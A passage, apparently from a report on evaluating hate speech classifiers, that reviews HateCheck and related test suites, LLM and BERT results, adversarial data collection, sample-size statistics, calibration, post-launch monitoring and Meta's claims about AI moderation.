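Eighteen of HateCheck's 29 tests contain different kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless contrasts, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants", or "All cocktails like these are vile" instead of the same remark about a group of people. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, so "You make me sick" is abusive but not hateful.

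The researchers wrote most of the cases as templates with a gap for a slur or the name of a group. They used seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This gave them 3,901 cases, and five trained annotators checked each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and any others made from the same templates. Of the 3,728 cases left, 69% were hateful.

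### Four systems from 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, one fine-tuned on Davidson's dataset of tweets and the other on Founta's. They also tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service from a company called Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system labelled correctly on some of the tests:

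| Test | Example | Right label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated praise | "[group] lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Dehumanising hate | "[group] are scum" | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Quoted hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
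| Missing letters | "[group] are a cancr" | Hateful | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces inside words | "I want to k i l l all [group]" | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits for letters | "[group] lives aren't worth sh1t" | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| All hateful cases | | | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | | | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

The two BERT models had macro F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70 on their held-out test sets. On HateCheck, they classified 63% and 60% of the cases correctly, which is worse than the 69% they would have got by flagging every case as hateful. Perspective classified 77% correctly.

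SiftNinja scored highest on negated hate, correctly labelling 96% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die" as non-hateful. But it missed 91% of all the hateful cases, so it evidently got these sentences right because it labelled almost everything non-hateful. The other negation test, which uses hateful sentences like "[group] lives do not matter", makes this obvious. If the two negation tests count equally, Perspective and SiftNinja each average about 50% and the BERT models 49% and 36%, while a program that always gave the same answer would average 50%. Perspective and SiftNinja made opposite mistakes, but neither showed any sign of handling negation.

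The results for quoted hate have a similar explanation. Perspective flagged 99% of the dehumanising sentences, but also 84% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. The systems were better at telling hateful uses of swear words from harmless ones. Perspective and the BERT models flagged 73% to 100% of the hateful sentences with swear words, and correctly passed at least 98% of the harmless ones, such as complaints about a bad day.

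Altered spelling affected the BERT models most. Across five kinds of alteration, their accuracy ranged from 38% to 70%, compared with 68% to 89% for Perspective. Altered spelling caused few misses in the audit of commercial services described earlier, probably because few of the posts it used contained such spellings. A low score on a functional test therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it causes errors in practice.

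The suite also revealed differences between groups. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified roughly 35% of the template sentences about women and roughly 70% of those about any other group. The one trained on Founta's tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data. A held-out test set from either collection would probably not reveal it, because a group that is rare in the training tweets is also rare in the test tweets.

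### How newer models score

Prompted language models did not solve all of these problems. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over prompts with different definitions of hate speech. Sentences that quote hate to condemn it were the hardest test for all three, with error rates of 94% for Llama 3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5. Llama 3 (37%) and Flan-T5 (22%) did much better on negated hate than the BERT models.

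The most recent results are far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies in late September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt named the category "hate speech" but did not define it. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 69% for Perspective and 56% and 57% for the BERT models. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, compared with 146 for Perspective.

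Even these high scores hide differences in accuracy between the groups targeted. HateCheck has 421 templates that use the same wording for all seven groups, so Wang and Song could change only the group. Hy4 changed its answer for at least one group in 10.5% of the hateful templates. It missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For MiniMax, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

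The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This distinction is partly defensible, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. It is harder to defend for "Women are just so sickening", which is about women as a group and which Hy4 also failed to label as hate speech.

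Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank slightly for Hy4 and DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also mentions national origin but not immigration status. With it in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. An operator using a policy prompt could easily cause the same error by leaving a group off the list.

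Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about what counts as hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups not protected under HateCheck's definition, such as "You are human garbage". Many platforms would want to remove that sentence anyway.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from models having seen the test. HateCheck's cases and labels are public, so they may well be in the pretraining text of recent models. Röttger and colleagues also suggested that developers write extra training examples resembling the tests their model fails. There seems to be no published check of whether current models were trained on the suite. The 26 shared errors are weak evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the labels would have got those cases right. But a model could have learned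 the style of the templates without learning every label. Young's finding that some guard models did much worse on new prompts than on public ones is another reason for caution.

### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, producing 36,582 cases. It omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also adds spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, such as Mandarin written in the Latin alphabet.

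After fine-tuning on labelled data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained on tweets, had a macro F1 of 0.85 on the held-out Spanish test set and 0.76 on the Italian one. On the targeted tests in Multilingual HateCheck, it scored 0.70 in both languages. Its higher held-out score in Spanish may only mean that the Spanish dataset was easier or had more surface cues.

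The model got its highest score, 0.72, in Mandarin, for which it had no labelled data. Its lowest scores were in Hindi (0.58) and Arabic (0.59). The suites differ somewhat between languages, so small differences in score mean little, but the same weaknesses appeared in all ten languages. Accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin, and accuracy on quoted hate ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish.

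More recent models can have similar trouble outside English. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) has functional tests for Southeast Asian languages. In one set of results, nine fine-tuned language models caught 98% to 100% of the hateful sentences with swear words, but correctly labelled only 25% to 63% of the harmless ones. There were probably very few harmless sentences, since all the scores on them are close to multiples of one eighth, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

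### Cases written by a language model

HateCheck's templates are simple and use the same words for every group, whereas real hate often draws on stereotypes about a particular group. For *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out the five on spelling. A second model checked whether each case matched its intended label and test. This check reduced the set from 5,874 cases to 4,731.

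They then compared the two suites using HateBERT, a BERT model with further pretraining on abusive Reddit posts. In ten of the 13 tests for hateful content, HateBERT was less accurate on the new cases than on the original ones. It was less accurate on the original cases in one test, and there was little difference in the other two. On three tests, including hate phrased as a question, the gap was up to 30 percentage points. For instance, HateBERT missed "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?", which contains no slur or swear word. A developer who used only the templates would have overestimated how well HateBERT detects hate expressed in mild words.

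The harmless cases gave the opposite result. HateBERT did worse on HateCheck in seven of the 11 tests and worse on the new suite in three, probably because HateCheck's harmless sentences contain more of the words that HateBERT associates with hate. GPT-3.5 also sometimes failed to write a difficult contrast. For example, one of its cases for reclaimed slurs, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur.

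The new labels are also less reliable. In a human-checked sample, about 93% of the labels were right, compared with near-perfect agreement on HateCheck. Errors at that rate could produce small differences between the suites, but not a 30-point gap. Jin, Wanner and Shvets also report that the new sentences are more natural, but they measured this by how predictable the sentences were to GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. That measure may favour text that another language model wrote.

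### New combinations of familiar parts

As the second section described, language can be new because it combines old words in new ways. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. People attack different groups in different ways, so a model may learn that "are parasites" is dehumanising only when the sentence is about certain groups.

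PLEAD is a dataset in which annotators marked the parts of each post, such as the target and the threat. Researchers used these parts to generate about 364,000 artificial posts in which every kind of target appears equally often with every kind of attack. They then trained Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, to mark threats.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 for marking threats |
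|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | PLEAD | 73.8% |
| PLEAD | Artificial posts | 56.6% |
| Artificial posts | Artificial posts | 76.1% |
| Artificial posts | PLEAD | 73.0% |

Every threatening phrase in the artificial posts had appeared in the PLEAD training data, but the model trained on that data often missed the phrases in new contexts. For example, it recognised "should be shot" in an attack on lesbians, but not in a sentence about what some people believe about Indigenous Australians. The artificial posts are clumsier than real ones, which may explain part of the drop in performance. But the model trained on the artificial posts did almost as well on PLEAD as the one trained on PLEAD itself, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

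For a broader test, Calabrese and colleagues built a benchmark called TARGET, with eight tests of about 1,000 posts each. Four of the tests combine:

- new targets with familiar attacks
- familiar targets with new attacks
- familiar targets and attacks with a new way of expressing disapproval, as in a post that criticises hate speech
- new targets with new attacks

The other four do the same for posts about hateful organisations and support for hate crimes. "New" means absent from the artificial training posts. The new targets include Mongolians, veterans and pregnant people, and Gemma's pretraining data would certainly have included such words.

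Models had to classify each post as harmless or as one of four kinds of hate. Gemma and a version of Llama 3.1 scored above 75% on PLEAD's own test set but only 46% to 47% on TARGET. Replacing three quarters of the training data with artificial posts raised the TARGET scores to between 49% and 50%, and the best result with any mixture was 51.5%. But the artificial posts also made models trained to mark the parts of a post more likely to wrongly label posts that criticise hate speech as hateful.

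Many of TARGET's labels are wrong, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. Language models wrote the posts, and although Calabrese and colleagues call the benchmark manually validated, they describe inspecting only 100 posts per test, of which about 76% had the correct label. A perfect model would score about 76%, and a model that scores 50% could be right about as many as 66% of the posts (0.50 / 0.76). By this rough calculation, wrong labels could account for more than half of the fall from 75% to 50%, although Calabrese and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task. The threat experiment is better evidence that new combinations are hard.

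### Failures that nobody listed

These suites can only find failures that somebody thought of. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on HateCheck shows the absence of a particular weakness, not a general strength. Its cases average nine words and have obvious labels, while real posts are often long, ambiguous or part of an argument. The suite is also fixed, so it contains no slang coined after its publication. These limits help explain why models that did well on HateCheck had very low precision on a random day of tweets, and why later versions of RoBERTa improved on HateCheck without improving on Reddit posts from different years.

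Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) looked for weaknesses without listing them first. Their method, in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, divides an existing dataset according to how a model represents the posts:

1. Fine-tune a model on the task and record the vector it computes for each post.
2. Group posts with similar vectors into clusters.
3. Put the cluster furthest from the others in the test set, then add its neighbours until the test set holds 10% of the posts, with the same share of each class as the training set.
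4. Train a new model on the remaining posts and test it on the ones held back.

The new model has to classify a whole region of posts that is missing from its training data. A random split would put posts from every region in both the training and test sets.

Four models from the BERT family scored about 82% F1 for hateful posts on a random split of a Reddit dataset. On the new split, most scores fell to between 0% and 25%. On HateXplain, a three-class dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, macro F1 fell by around 36 points, to about the level of random guessing or below. Models trained on the remaining HateXplain data did about as well as usual on a separate random sample of its posts, so the training data did not cause the drop. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three, so developers can compare several models on the same split.

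Züfle and colleagues found no simple description of what made these test sets hard. On HateXplain, scores fell more when the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts and contained more rare words. On the Reddit dataset, the only significant factor was how many categories of hate keywords were scarce in the training data.

These scores are close to a worst case. The method picks its test posts using a model already trained on their labels, and on HateXplain it chose a group of posts between the hateful and the harmless regions. Some of those posts may be hard for any classifier, whatever its training data. Züfle and colleagues say their splits probably underestimate performance in real use. When a model fails on such a split, its developer also has to read the misclassified posts to work out what they have in common, whereas a failed HateCheck test comes with a description of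 the problem.

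## How should a classifier be tested before it is deployed?

No single test finds every failure described so far, so a developer needs several. The table lists six in a sensible order, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The first two use labelled posts the developer already has, and the last two need access to a live platform.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
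|---|---|---|
| Train on older posts and test on later ones | Losses as words and topics change | The effect of changes after the last labelled post |
| Hold out a whole source, target group or family of slang | Dependence on the habits of one collection | Failures on language missing from every collection |
| Run paired functional tests | Specific weaknesses, such as ignoring "not" | Weaknesses nobody listed |
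| Have people who know the community write hard cases | Unlisted weaknesses and current slang | How often such posts occur |
| Label a random sample of real posts | Error rates in actual use | Rare failures, and codewords the raters don't know |
| Run the classifier silently beside the existing process | Technical faults, workload and disagreements | Posts that both systems miss, and how users will react |

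Before testing, the developer should write down the highest miss rate and false alarm rate it will accept. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that any score was good enough. The developer should also run a trivial program, such as one that flags everything, on every test. Several classifiers in earlier sections seemed to perform well until someone compared them with such a program.

### Splits that imitate new language

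The first test is a chronological split, in which the classifier is trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. The threshold and other settings must also be chosen using only the older posts, or information from the later period leaks into the classifier. Reposts and near-copies should be removed, and each author's posts should stay on one side of the split. The gap between training and testing should match the planned use. If the operator intends to retrain once a year, a test on posts from the following month will overstate how well the classifier will perform.

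The second test leaves a whole category out of the training data. To hold out a family of slang, for instance, the developer could remove every post with a sound-alike respelling such as "seggs", then test the classifier on those posts. Removing only the posts with "seggs" would be a weaker test, because the classifier could learn the pattern from other respellings.

This test has a flaw with pretrained models, because removing "seggs" from the labelled data doesn't remove it from the pretraining text, so the word may not be new to the model. The developer can instead test with words coined after the model's training cutoff, or with invented ones, as Carpenter and colleagues did when they replaced opioid slang with Pokémon names. If a language model works from a policy prompt and has no labelled training data, the developer only needs to consider the training cutoff.

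### Pairs for the operator's own rules

HateCheck is a reasonable starting point for functional tests, but it doesn't cover a particular platform's rules or recent vocabulary. A developer can add pairs of test sentences to cover these, such as one that uses "gammon" as an insult and another that uses it in a recipe.

Pairs can also expose technical limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A customer could have found the limit by putting the same hateful sentence at the start of one long, harmless comment and at the end of another.

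### Hard cases written over several rounds

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on hard cases. The researchers started with a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 published datasets. Trained annotators then wrote texts to fool the model, and could see its answer to each one. The researchers added these texts to the training data, trained a new model, and asked the annotators to fool that one. The 20 annotators worked over four months, in four rounds of about 10,000 texts each.

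From the second round on, half the texts were edited versions of others, changed just enough to reverse the correct label. "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", for example, negates an attack. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputed cases.

| Round | Training data of the model under attack | All texts misclassified | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
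| 1 | Published datasets | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | The same plus round 1 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | The same plus rounds 1 to 3 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's prose swaps the last two columns for rounds 1 and 4, but only this arrangement fits its own counts.)

The total error rate halved, but all of the improvement after round 2 was on harmless texts. The models in rounds 3 and 4 missed slightly more of the hateful texts than the round 2 model did. They weren't necessarily worse, because the annotators were getting better at fooling them and writing more subtle hate. Subtle hostility fooled the models 46% of the time on average, compared with 18% for threats. On the other hand, annotators did not see the model's answers when they edited texts, so half the material in the later rounds was less precisely aimed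 at the model than in round 1.

A fairer comparison uses the same test texts for every model. Vidgen and colleagues kept back a tenth of each round for this, and the macro F1 scores were:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published datasets | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
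| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Adding the first round's texts to the training data doubled the score on that round's test but did not improve the score on the round 4 test, because the model had learned to resist only one set of tricks. Adding the second round's texts helped much more widely. It raised the score on the round 4 test from 0.61 to 0.75 before the model had trained on anything from rounds 3 or 4. The second round was the first to include edited pairs, and its annotators also worked from a list of known weaknesses, so either could explain the wider improvement. Adding the third round's texts made almost no further difference.

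A developer who stops after one round may therefore have fixed only the failures the writers found first. The final round should be used only for testing, because the classifier will score too high on texts like those it has just trained on.

A classifier can use signs of who wrote a text as a surface cue. In round 2, the model scored well when the same annotators had written the training and test texts, but substantially worse when the researchers held some annotators' work out of training. After that, the researchers took about half of each test set from people who had written none of the training texts.

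Later versions of these RoBERTa models did far better on HateCheck but no better on Reddit posts from different years. Part of the HateCheck gain may come from round 2's list of weaknesses, which resembled HateCheck's tests. Error rates on invented hard cases, like those on functional tests, don't show how often a model fails on ordinary posts.

For new slang, who writes the test cases matters more than how many there are. The professional moderators who did so poorly on young people's slang could hardly have written good test cases for it, but teenagers could. Similarly, members of the groups targeted by coded insults could write test cases for those insults. Writing test cases exposes people to a lot of hatred, which is a reason to pay them properly and keep the team small. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage.

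### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a classifier catches all 300 hateful posts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the posts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a classifier catches all 300 of the posts it should flag in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of such posts, because a classifier with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. When a test has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of posts, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 posts. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

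The same rule applies to false alarms. The classifier in the earlier example needed a false positive rate of about 0.01% to keep its precision on real traffic. Showing that it meets this rate would require testing it on roughly 30,000 harmless posts with no false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If a developer makes 300 sentences by putting 30 group names into ten templates, a classifier that handles one version of a template will probably handle most other versions of it. The test then provides about as much evidence as a number of independent cases closer to ten than to 300.

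More importantly, the 1% applies only to language like that in the test. If all 300 posts date from last year, the classifier could still miss every post that contains this month's new insult. Even a random sample of current hateful posts can leave out a new word. If a codeword appears in 0.2% of hateful posts, the chance that a sample of 300 doesn't include it is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. On the day that Tonneau and colleagues sampled Twitter, 0.2% of the hateful tweets would have been several thousand tweets.

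### Random samples of real posts

A random sample of current traffic is the only test in the plan that doesn't depend on someone guessing where the classifier will fail. But if 0.5% of posts are hateful, people have to read about 60,000 posts to find 300 hateful ones.

Testers can label fewer posts if they sample flagged and unflagged posts separately. A few hundred flagged posts give a good estimate of precision. Misses are much harder to measure because they are rare among unflagged posts. In a million posts, the classifier from the earlier example catches 4,000 of the 5,000 hateful ones, and the 1,000 it misses are among 976,100 unflagged posts.

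If raters read 3,000 of the passed posts, they will find about three hateful ones. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 200 to 2,850 per million posts, so recall could be anything from 58% to 95%. If an operator reports high precision and a recall of "about 80%" on this evidence, the precision figure is fairly reliable but the recall figure is very uncertain.

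Raters can narrow the interval by reading more posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But a post with a new codeword may score very low, so some of the posts they read must still be chosen at random. Raters should judge posts without seeing the classifier's score, and some of them should know the community's slang, unlike the rater in the opioid study who did not recognise "actavis".

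### Running silently

In a silent run, the new classifier labels live posts, but the existing moderators and software keep making the decisions without using its labels. This tends to reveal faults that don't show up in a test file, such as posts being cut short or losing emoji before they reach the model. The operator also learns how many posts the classifier would send to human reviewers each day.

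The most useful results are the posts the two systems disagree about. If they disagree about 2% of a million posts, people can label a random 500 of those 20,000 and estimate which system is right more often. The old system's decisions can't be treated as correct, because it also misjudges some kinds of posts.

Two systems trained on the same moderators' past decisions may both miss a new insult, in which case comparing their outputs won't reveal it. Users also have no reason to change their wording until the classifier starts removing posts. Some will then look for spellings that get through, so an operator might first let it remove posts in a few communities and repeat the tests there.

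### Passing uncertain posts to people

An operator can let a classifier decide only the clear cases, for example by removing posts that score above 0.9, leaving up those below 0.4 and sending the rest to a moderator. This works only if the doubtful posts get the middle scores.

The usual check is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the posts it scores at about 0.8 deserve the label. To test this, the developer groups labelled posts by score and compares each group's average score with the share that raters marked as hateful.

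Perspective's scores are not calibrated for real comment sections because, as the first section explained, Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose they were perfectly calibrated on that collection, and a site has one toxic comment in 100 but is otherwise the same. The odds behind each score then have to be multiplied by 1/99:

| Score | Chance that the comment is toxic on the site |
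|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

An operator who removed everything above 0.95 as near-certain would mostly be removing harmless comments.

Recalibrating on a random sample of the site's own comments corrects for how rare hateful comments are, but it doesn't make scores reliable for unfamiliar words. If 10,000 comments all score 0.05 and 500 of them are hateful, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that group. If 40 of those comments contain a new insult and all 40 are hateful, their scores should be close to 1, but they are too small a share of the group for a calibration check to reveal the error.

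For example, the toy classifier gave "[group] are [invented insult]" a score of 0.27. A system that sends moderators only posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.9 would leave the insult up without review. The score is low because the classifier has no evidence about the invented word, but the system treats the post as harmless. An old word with a new sense can be worse, because a model that strongly associates "gammon" with food may give the insult a low score that looks confident.

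Operators therefore need reasons to refer a post that do not depend on its score, such as user reports, a sudden rise in the use of a word, or disagreement between two models trained on different data. The classifier that distinguishes old posts from new ones, which Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate the distance between collections, could also pick out posts unlike anything in the training data. It would have trouble with "gammon" because the word itself is not new. A small random sample of low-scoring posts would eventually include some of the posts this classifier misses, though perhaps not soon.

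Referral also costs time, and it achieves little if the moderators don't know the slang either.

### Testing after launch

Even a classifier that passes every test can change later without its users knowing. Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective is the best-documented case. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, as described in the first section, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark, so a model could have moved up or down without being changed itself.

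The retraining may well have made Perspective better. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), which reported the rescoring, found that the prompts that moved most sharply from non-toxic to toxic seemed to contain slurs. An earlier update had made Perspective treat identity terms more equally, according to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which compared its first and fifth toxicity models. That paper recommended publishing new test results with every release. Without these results and version numbers, a customer cannot know whether last year's tests still apply.

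Customers can detect such changes by sending the same texts repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that does this automatically with 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, in English and Chinese. At regular intervals, the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the passages, and records any refusals. It also sends the passages to OpenAI's moderation service.

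Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. The system also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues note political events at the time that might be connected, but they don't claim to have shown a cause. Most of these results concern chatbots' refusals rather than classifiers on a social media platform, but the method would work for either.

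Testing on a fixed set of texts can reveal changes in the model but not in the language, so the operator also needs a newly labelled random sample of recent texts every month or so.

The way reviewers label posts can change too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. If current reviewers relabelled some old posts without knowing which were old, testers could distinguish a change in labelling standards from a change in the posts.

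The same report describes a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very short time. Monthly samples could easily miss a bug like this, and a sudden jump in removals or appeals would reveal it sooner. Meta also says it is starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is. If the measuring model misses the same posts as the model that removes content, those posts will be left out of the statistics too. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar circularity with Perspective, which developers used both to filter language models' training text and to grade the resulting models.

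### Meta's claim about its newer systems

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had already replaced about half of human moderation requests. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

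*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what several employees anonymously told the Guardian in November 2026. They said the change had been a mess, and that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake.

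Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that no one has independently checked these internal figures, and that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

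Both accounts could be true. Suppose the test had the following mix of posts:

| Language | Share of test posts | Reviewers' error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| All others | 20% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Total | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall and 35% more outside English. These numbers are invented, but nothing Meta has published rules them out.

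Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the testing in general terms. Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, uses the system only if it consistently does better than current methods, and monitors its accuracy afterwards. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and understand changing slang and regional code words. Its example of the nuances they have found is a fake website that imitated a sporting goods shop, which isn't evidence about slang.

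The same page reports much larger gains for adult sexual solicitation, where the AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If this result and the 13% come from comparable tests, the improvement elsewhere must be below 13%, and in some areas the AI may do worse than people.

A few anonymous employees can describe failures they have seen, but not how common those failures are or whether human reviewers would have failed less often. Infobae also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025. The rise could come from more mistakes or from more people reporting to the group, and the records don't establish that AI caused each removal.

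Meta publishes the precision of its removals, which it estimates from samples (*Precision*, 2025). Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. These wrongful removals made up under 0.1% of all content, but with hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, there could have been a hundred million or more of them.

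Precision doesn't measure violations that stay up, so a platform can often raise it by removing only the most obvious ones. Social Media Today argues that Meta has made this trade-off, with fewer wrongful removals but more harmful content left up.

To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish:

- the number of wrongful removals and the number of missed violations, for the AI and for reviewers, with a definition of each
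- how it chose the posts, and whether the AI and the reviewers judged the same ones with the same context
- who decided the right answers, and whether they knew which answer came from the AI
- results and sample sizes for each language and policy area, with separate results for recent slang
- which model it tested, and when

The last item matters because Meta's figures of 13% and 10% may not describe the model now in use. Meta was already giving the same figures earlier in the year, and The Decoder reports that it had been using Google's Gemini before it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

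The samples would also have to be large. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and the AI 8.7%, a test that gives them separate sets of posts needs about 8,000 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each additional language with similar error rates would need the same number. Fewer decisions would be enough if the reviewers and the AI judged the same posts. Outside experts who speak those languages would need to relabel some of the posts, since Meta's reviewers may not recognise local slang either.

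The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has urged Meta to publish the test results for its AI moderation models so that outsiders can see how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the potential benefits, including better moderation in languages with few resources, but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

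### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires all but the smallest online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools, and the number of decisions the service reversed after complaints. Article 42 requires very large platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

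That breakdown could partly test what the employees said about languages other than English, but it doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, which are not official EU languages. The two articles also don't specify how to measure errors, so a platform could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That measure leaves out missed violations and wrongful removals that nobody appealed. The articles also don't require an equivalent error rate for human reviewers, so even a complete report could not confirm that Meta's AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people.
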